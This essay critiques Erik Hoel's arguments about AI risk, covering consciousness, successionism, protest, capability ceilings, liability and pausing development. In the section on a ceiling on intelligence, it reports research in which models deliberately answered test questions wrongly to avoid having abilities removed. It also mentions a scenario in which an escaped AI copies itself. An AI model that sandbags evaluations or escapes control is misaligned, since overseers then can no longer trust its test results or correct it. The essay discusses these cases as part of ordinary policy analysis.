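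People who worry about AI often get called Luddites, after the English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s. Hoel answers that those machines surpassed people in strength and dexterity, which mattered little because "We conquered the world through our intelligence." In The Intrinsic Perspective, he adds that no earlier technology is comparable and mocks an OpenAI co-founder for likening AI to electricity.

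The real Luddites are closer to Hoel than he allows. Many were skilled men who had spent years learning a trade, and they hated employers using machines and untrained labour to make shoddy cloth. Hoel's complaint about companies and sludge is very similar. Machines have also replaced mental work, not only muscle. "Computer" used to be a job title for people who did sums, and chess remains popular decades after a program beat the world champion.

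Hoel can fairly say that those machines were narrow, and that people displaced by one could move on to something else. But even if a machine is better at everything, people can still have what economists call a comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can use an hour of computing to draft 100 contracts or 20 lesson plans, while a person can draft one of either in an hour. The AI gives up five contracts for each lesson plan it drafts, while the person gives up only one. As long as computing is scarce, it makes sense to leave some lesson plans to people.

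This shows that people would still have something useful to do, but not that it would pay enough to live on. Horses could still pull carts after the tractor arrived, yet the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in the 1910s to about 3 million in 1960. So I think Hoel's reply to the Luddite comparison holds for jobs. He is less convincing on human worth, because most people are already worse than somebody else at everything they do, and their families don't seem to value them less for it.

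### From doubt to disproof

Hoel told Roberts he doubted that language models were conscious, but said science had no agreed way to tell. In his second 2023 essay, he gave this uncertainty as another reason to slow down. He asked whether everyone was happy for Microsoft to start and end Sydney a thousand times a minute if there was even a 5% chance that it was sentient.

A model's answer when asked if it is conscious is weak evidence either way. As Astral Codex Ten's *The New AI Consciousness Paper* points out, a program that imitates human writing will tend to call itself conscious, and companies don't want that, so they make it deny being conscious.

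Hoel had worked on the problem before, in *Falsification and consciousness* (Kleiner and Hoel, 2020), which starts from how scientists test a theory of consciousness. They use the theory to predict an experience from data about a system's internal workings, such as a brain scan. They separately infer the experience from the system's behavior, such as a person's report of seeing red. If the prediction and the inference disagree, the theory has failed.

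A different system can give the same reports. For example, mathematicians can "unfold" a network with feedback loops into one whose signals only run forwards, without changing its outputs. Integrated information theory, which Hoel helped to develop as a student, implies that the first network may be conscious and the second cannot be. The reports are identical, so on this evidence the theory must be wrong about one of them. The same substitution is a problem for any theory based on inner workings. A theory based only on the reports avoids this problem, but then its prediction repeats the evidence, so no experiment could prove it wrong.

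In 2023 Hoel wrote that he and Kleiner had "pretty much proved" that consciousness and intelligence are independent. They hadn't, because they showed only that there is a serious problem with testing theories of consciousness, not that an intelligent system without experiences can exist. Ganesh also argues, in *No Substitute for Functionalism* (2020), that the problem does not arise for a broad class of theories that define consciousness by how a system functions.

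By the end of 2025 Hoel had gone from doubt to certainty. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) runs roughly as follows:

1. In principle, a lookup table listing a response to every possible input could give exactly the same answers as a language model. So could a very wide network with a single layer between input and output.
2. No informative theory could call the table conscious, because there is nothing to it except the list.
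3. A theory that calls the language model conscious must therefore rely on something the table lacks, such as extra layers.
4. But the table's answers are the same, so they are equally good evidence that the table is conscious. The theory says it isn't, and so fails its own test.
5. No testable theory can therefore count language models as conscious, and so they are not.

Hoel argues that humans escape this argument because we never stop learning. Every experience changes the brain a little, so a fixed table cannot stand in for it. A language model's connections stay fixed while it is in use, even as it takes in a conversation. In *Proving (literally) that ChatGPT isn't conscious*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, he suggests that language models' lack of consciousness is why they remain "pale shadows" of human intellectual work. That description no longer fits well after the mathematics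 of 2026.

The critic julianrdcosta calculates in *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious* that a lookup table for Pythia-12b, a small model of about 40 gigabytes, would take up 1.8 × 10<sup>9641</sup> bytes, far more than a galaxy full of data centres could hold. Nobody could ever watch such a table answer a question, so the critic says it provides no evidence to compare. Hoel replied that if someone described a machine that would refute general relativity, physicists wouldn't relax just because it was too big to build. I think Hoel has the better argument, because the table is there to test the logic of a theory, and its size doesn't affect that.

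The fourth step is harder to defend. In *Why "A Disproof of LLM Consciousness" fails*, the blogger jackmastermind imagines medieval scholars who agree to count as water anything that looks like water. Someone then makes pure alcohol, and they announce that water can't be made of hydrogen and oxygen. They have refuted only their own test. Similarly, someone who took a chatbot's talk of pain seriously could stop doing so after learning that the words came from a list. What a system says may be evidence only if something suitable produced it.

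The fifth step assumes that a true and testable theory of consciousness exists, a gap Hoel partly acknowledges. Without that assumption, he has shown only that nobody could ever have a testable theory on which language models are conscious, which is interesting but doesn't tell us whether they are. The same blogger had objected earlier, in *Did Erik Hoel just disprove LLM consciousness?*, that the proof simply assumes two established positions are false. One holds that consciousness is nothing beyond the processes behind our reports of it, and the other that the mind acts on matter in measurable ways. Hoel answered that both are extreme and that neither would make language models conscious anyway. He may be right, but the conclusion that language models aren't conscious would then follow from those positions rather than from his proof.

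None of this makes it likely that today's chatbots feel anything. The critic doubts it too, putting the probability well under 50%. Hoel's argument is a good reason to distrust what chatbots say about themselves, but it doesn't rule out that they feel something.

### The next level of us

Hoel told Roberts that perhaps one of the worst futures imaginable is one in which machines replace people altogether. If the Earth in 200 years held only AIs pursuing "inscrutable mechanical goals", he said, we would have extinguished consciousness for the sake of stock options. Machines might still be building and calculating, but nobody would be there to enjoy or even notice any of it.

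It would be a dreadful waste, but a planet of machines that suffered would surely be worse, and Hoel seems to have considered something like it, judging by his questions about Sydney. His disproof covers models like the original GPT-4, whose connections no longer change, so it doesn't show that our successors would be unconscious. It leaves open whether a model might be conscious during training, and Hoel allows that continual learning, which AI researchers are pursuing, could change the result. He adds that learning alone wouldn't guarantee consciousness, so machines two centuries from now could be either conscious or unconscious.

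Some people would welcome such machines, and Roberts put their case to Hoel. AI learns from everything humans have written, composed and painted, he said, so it is "just the next level of us". The roboticist Hans Moravec called such machines our "mind children" in 1988, and the computer scientist Richard Sutton has argued more recently that we should prepare for AI to succeed us and not fear it. Parents hope their children will outdo them, and no species lasts forever. If we value knowledge, beauty and kindness, it seems parochial to insist that only creatures with our DNA may carry them on.

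Roberts, who takes the idea of God seriously, objected on religious grounds. For a believer who thinks human beings have a special role in the world, being supplanted by something "better" is not a goal. Hoel later found some support in the Vatican. In *Don't dethrone consciousness*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, he discusses a papal encyclical on AI that, as he reads it, rests entirely on the claim that AI is not conscious. He writes that a parent feels love for a newborn, while a chatbot that expresses love is only acting.

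Hoel mostly answers the successor view with ridicule. He compares it to worshipping Xanon, Supreme Dark Lord of the Galaxy, which he says is funny at parties until Xanon's first messengers arrive. He is probably right that most people, especially parents, would be appalled, but that doesn't make the view wrong. His argument about consciousness is better, because a successor that experiences nothing can't enjoy beauty or care about anyone. But it wouldn't persuade someone who wanted only conscious successors. Hoel would then have to fall back on the simpler argument that the people alive now and their children, whom nobody has asked, have a claim not to be replaced, however good the replacement.

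## Whether AI development can and should be slowed

Hoel thinks that the public should decide whether companies may build such machines, and that it will get a say only if it makes a fuss. In The Intrinsic Perspective, he asks readers to imagine someone in 1970 who was convinced that climate change was dangerous. That person could have thought of excellent reasons why the world would never cooperate, and nobody had a workable plan. Hoel says the right response in 1970 was to protest anyway, and that people who fear AI are now in the same position. He thinks plans can come later, when it is clearer how the technology works and who has it.

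Hoel signed a petition to unplug Bing, and he suggested throwing soup on OpenAI's doors and gluing oneself to the floor of Microsoft's lobby. Climate protesters had recently thrown soup at a van Gogh. Hoel hated seeing it but came to accept the logic, because he thinks people do nothing about a threat until they get worked up. In a footnote, he rules out violence, which he considers immoral and certain to backfire.

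Hoel's evidence that protest works on AI companies is thin. He points to a statement OpenAI published just after the reports about Sydney and is sure the timing was no coincidence, though it could easily have been.

The climate precedent is mixed too. The world now emits about two and a half times as much carbon dioxide from fossil fuels as it did in 1970. Forecasts of future warming have fallen, partly because solar panels became much cheaper. Activists helped win the subsidies that lowered the price, but cheap solar power is still a technical fix, and Hoel has little faith in technical fixes for AI. He compares alignment research to carbon capture, which would be welcome if it arrived but nobody should count on. Protest and engineering might be enough if AI takes fifty years to become dangerous, but Hoel thinks it might take five.

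### A middling job

Hoel doesn't expect anyone to handle AI well. On EconTalk he said that humanity had done "a middling job" of controlling nuclear weapons, since only about nine countries have them. Only two have been used in war. In the first essay he is willing to give humanity a D on both nuclear weapons and climate change, because any passing grade means there is still a future.

This is a sensible answer to people who won't act without a perfect plan, but whether partial success is enough depends on the threat. Climate damage increases gradually, so three degrees of warming is bad but better than four. In Hoel's worst case for AI, one escaped system could copy itself a million times, so containing 99 dangerous systems out of 100 would still be a failure. Partial success with AI is enough only if the early accidents are small and people learn from them.

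Hoel uses lab leaks as evidence both for and against our ability to control dangerous technology. He tells Roberts that COVID probably came from a laboratory, which is disputed, and that this shows how badly we control our own biology. Later he says it is astounding that leaks don't happen all the time, and gives this as an example of people doing a middling job of control. If he is right about COVID, a single mistake in a mostly careful industry killed millions of people.

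### Battleships and alarm clocks

Hoel thinks AI should be easier to control than nuclear weapons because so few organisations can build it. He told Roberts that at most ten companies could, and perhaps only three. In the second essay he says that Microsoft has no army, that a leading researcher costs as much as an NFL quarterback, and that ChatGPT costs about $600,000 a day to run. He expected the costs to rise, leaving even fewer companies able to compete.

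Hoel draws on George Orwell's 1945 essay "You and the Atom Bomb". Orwell thought that a bomb as cheap as an alarm clock might have plunged the world back into barbarism, while one as expensive as a battleship would more likely end large wars but prolong "a peace that is no peace". Hoel hopes AI will stay as expensive as a battleship, because governments would then have only a few companies to regulate. Orwell was gloomier about expensive weapons, because he thought they favoured despots while cheap ones gave ordinary people a chance.

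Hoel was right about the most advanced models. The leading companies now spend tens of billions of dollars a year, mostly on computing, and the main American ones are few enough that their heads sat around one table at the White House in September 2026. He was wrong to doubt that startups would matter. Anthropic, which was two years old at the time of the interview, now makes some of the strongest models.

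He was also wrong about how well the leaders would guard their work. Facebook's parent company, Meta, had shared a language model with researchers, and somebody had posted it on the message board 4chan. Hoel predicted that Meta would not share another. In July 2023, less than five months after the interview, Meta released Llama 2 for almost anyone to download and use, including most businesses.

Hoel doubted that Chinese companies would make the next breakthroughs, because they had often copied published techniques. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best public model at reasoning. By 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese. Hoel has been right in one respect, since American companies still lead. But *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive,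 Dario Amodei, as saying that the lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

Hoel also suggested that the Chinese government might shut down AI research if it became alarmed, as he said it had done with Bitcoin mining in 2017. (It closed Bitcoin exchanges that year and banned mining in 2021.) So far it has promoted AI.

The lead can stay expensive while catching up gets cheap. Say it costs $1 billion to train the best model today, and that better chips and methods cut the cost of matching it to a third every year. After five years, matching it costs

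$1 billion ÷ 3<sup>5</sup> ≈ $4 million

By then the newest model might cost $20 billion to build. Only a few companies could afford that, but hundreds could afford to build the old one, or could just download it if it were an open-weight model. Governments could therefore slow the leaders by regulating a few companies, but keeping everybody from building models above some fixed level of ability would get harder each year.

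### A ceiling on intelligence

Hoel's proposals include a fixed level of that kind. Companies would agree, perhaps under public pressure, not to make AI significantly smarter than any living person. They would give each new model a broad cognitive test and make sure it did not outscore every human on every part. He thinks this would cost them little, because a profitable search engine needs to give good answers on many subjects, not brilliant ones.

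Roberts told Hoel he was being naive, because a company could train its model to do badly on the test. Hoel replied that he would never rely on the test alone. But the weakness Roberts identified is serious, because a low score is much easier to fake than a high one, and the model might fake it without the company's help. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), the evaluation group Apollo Research gave models an arithmetic test and let them find a document saying that high scores would lead developers to remove some of the models' abilities. Several models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then deliberately got answers wrong.

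The words "all the parts" also leave a loophole. A model could surpass everyone at mathematics, programming and biology and stay within the limit as long as somebody could beat it on one other part. A rule against surpassing people at any part would be stricter, but it would have banned pocket calculators.

Roberts pointed to a more encouraging precedent. Countries stopped building ever larger nuclear bombs, although he didn't know how anyone would enforce such a limit. The largest ever tested was a Soviet bomb of about 50 megatons in 1961. But countries lost interest in larger bombs mainly because accurate missiles made them unnecessary, and companies have no similar reason to lose interest in more intelligent machines.

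In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want rival companies to agree to the limits and to show that they have adequate safeguards before each increase in capability. Their reason resembles Hoel's. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them as saying that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Unlike Hoel, they would let AI surpass the best humans, and would loosen the limits as confidence in the safeguards grew.

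They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which comes from the error used in training. Average the error over many words, then raise *e*, about 2.718, to that power:

perplexity = *e*<sup>average error</sup>

An average error of 1.6 gives a perplexity of about 5, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. It takes little compute to calculate and has tended to fall as models become more capable.

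But perplexity measures only how well a model predicts text. Companies also use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. This could make a model much better at breaking into computers without making it any better at predicting text. A limit on perplexity therefore has much the same weakness as Hoel's test, because a model could become more dangerous while staying within the limit.

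In the short commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls OpenAI's proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism will be fair if the companies can raise the limit whenever they reach it.

### Letting people sue

Hoel's other legal idea, which needs no test of intelligence, is to make companies liable for the text their models generate, so that they could be sued over any fact a model invented. Section 230, an American law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a hearing in February 2023 that the law wouldn't cover text written by an AI. Hoel urged rich people who worried about AI, such as Elon Musk, to find a suitable case and pay to take it to the Court.

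The Court decided the case Gorsuch was hearing without ruling on Section 230. Lower courts have since ruled both for and against AI companies. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, and the same month a judge in Georgia ruled for OpenAI against a radio host who had sued because ChatGPT made up an accusation about him.

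Liability is a good way to make companies careful about ordinary harm, but an odd way to prevent extinction, the harm Hoel fears most, because nobody could sue afterward. Hoel also writes that AI is controllable at present only because it is "occasionally dumb rather than consistently brilliant", scatterbrained and stuck in a chat window. Lawsuits over mistakes would give companies a strong reason to make their models more reliable, and so to remove the first of these limits.

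### Who gets the levers

Roberts doubted that politicians would do any of this well. He said the political system was not good at responding thoughtfully to existential threats, and he expected it to get worse as people found it harder to tell humans from machines. Hoel replied that companies respond to public opinion even without laws, because they want to be liked.

The agreement from the White House meeting is a fair test of that answer. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight in September 2026. Hoel had asked for companies to sign up to voluntary safety standards, and the accord fits that request. It isn't legally binding, however, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026).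 *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On that description, the accord does not slow companies down, which was Hoel's reason for wanting standards.

Cowen, who had asked for a better case that AI would destroy mankind, worried about governments doing too much. According to the episode description he reposted on his blog, people worried about AI are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state because of a risk that is far from certain. Roberts had a similar worry about climate policy, that some people want control over it for their own reasons.

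Hoel can point out that people accept rules on pollution without agreeing on exactly how warm the planet will get. He is right that uncertainty alone is no argument against regulation. But how much power the state would need depends on how many people can build dangerous AI. Inspecting ten companies would not greatly threaten anyone's freedom. If thousands of groups could build it, a government would have to watch who buys chips, what they run on them and what they download. I think Cowen's objection is weak against slowing the leading companies but strong against a permanent limit on everyone.

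### Betting the planet

Hoel criticizes Altman most harshly. He supposes that Altman knows the risk but expects benefits so large that the gamble looks worthwhile on average. Hoel compares Altman to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, on the grounds that both men were gambling with things that belonged to other people. The comparison is unfair to Altman in one way, because a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

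The expected value of a bet is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. Take a bet with a 90% chance of multiplying your money by ten and a 10% chance of losing everything:

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

On average you get back nine times your stake, which sounds superb. Now bet everything you have ten times in a row. Your chance of still having any money is

0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.35

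The expected return is now about 3.5 billion times your original stake, but you will probably end up with nothing. The average is so large only because the 35% who win multiply their money ten billion times.

Roberts answered with a rule from the risk writer Nassim Taleb that you have to stay in the game, which means avoiding ruin matters more than maximising the average. Bankman-Fried had openly rejected this rule in 2022, when Cowen asked him about a game with a 51% chance of doubling the Earth and a 49% chance of destroying it. He said he would play, and keep playing.

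Does this apply to AI? If building it is a single decision, the chance of survival in the example stays at 90%, and the arithmetic of repeated bets is irrelevant. One can still refuse the bet without giving up on expected value. The calculation above counts ruin as zero, as if extinction were like having an empty wallet. If you count it as a loss of 100 instead, the same bet is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1

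The disagreement is then about how bad extinction would be and how likely it is, and nobody has a good way to measure either.

It may not be a single decision, however, because companies keep building new models. If each one carried an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of getting through fifty without one would be about 61%. Amodei (2026) rejects this reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that AI is not like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" because the risk depends on how people build and govern it. He is right that the odds aren't fixed, and what engineers learn from one model may make the next one safer. But even a careful company exposes people to a risk they never agreed to, and it doesn't control how careful its rivals are.

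Taleb's rule doesn't settle the matter either, because doing without AI has risks too, such as a terrible pandemic that AI might have helped stop. Hoel says that we may one day cure cancer without AI. Waiting would mean more deaths, since cancer kills about ten million people a year, but humanity could still benefit from a late cure and could not recover from extinction. This is a good argument for going slowly, but a weaker one for never building AI.

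Hoel's evidence about Altman's state of mind is Altman's remark that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", though there would be great companies in the meantime. Hoel told Roberts he hadn't looked into the context. Altman made the remark in June 2015, in an on-stage interview at an Airbnb conference (Weinberger, 2015, *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm says we're in a 'mega-bubble'*). He was then running the startup investor Y Combinator, and OpenAI was not founded until that December. Shin (2023), in *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed*, judged that he was at least partly joking.

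Hoel uses the remark in his first essay to show that recent progress had alarmed the people responsible for it, but the remark was about eight years old, too old to show this. It does show that Altman was thinking about the danger before he helped found OpenAI. In the same interview, Altman said that if he were President Obama he might commit $100 billion to AI safety research. He also complained that people fear a dramatic nuclear meltdown more than the slow harm of living next to a coal plant, which is nearly the opposite of Hoel's advice to panic.

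### If we don't, somebody else will

When Roberts asked him to argue Altman's side, Hoel suggested that Altman might expect somebody to build AI anyway and want to do it more safely than a reckless rival would. Hoel called that an honourable motive, if it was the real one. Altman made a very similar argument to the podcaster Theo Von in July 2025, saying that if OpenAI didn't move quickly, someone else would, and AI might slip out of the hands of those most mindful of its consequences (Fortune, 2025).

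In 2023, Hoel answered the objection that rivals would continue if one developer stopped mostly by discussing who those rivals could be. He said North Korea lacked the capacity and the American military lacked the talent and the data. He was probably right about both, but the rivals that matter are the other leading companies. Each can reasonably cite the others as an excuse for not stopping alone, but that doesn't explain why they shouldn't all stop together.

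On 22 March 2023, between the recording and release of the interview, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, but no leading company paused.

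Amodei still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first and because he believes it can be built safely. But he wants to slow down. He proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies, and let the government block dangerous models. He also wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one. Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It is also trying out a 14-day waiting period.

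Postponing training by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, according to the median estimate in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response from the forecasters at the AI Futures Project. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay is short because Anthropic's other research continues, so when training starts it can use six more weeks of improvements. The waiting periods would cause longer delays. Lifland's model suggests that 14 days, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and 60 to 90 days by about two months. These estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that slowing research matters more than postponing any one model.

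The small gaps between competitors also limit what anyone can achieve by slowing down alone. Amodei says the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the leader stopped completely, another would therefore catch up within months. If all the American companies stopped, Chinese companies would probably catch up within a year. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, so he wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the negotiations failed, he would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China. Amodei also wants coordination with China, and in September the White House took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline might help the two countries manage an accident, but it wouldn't commit either to slowing down.
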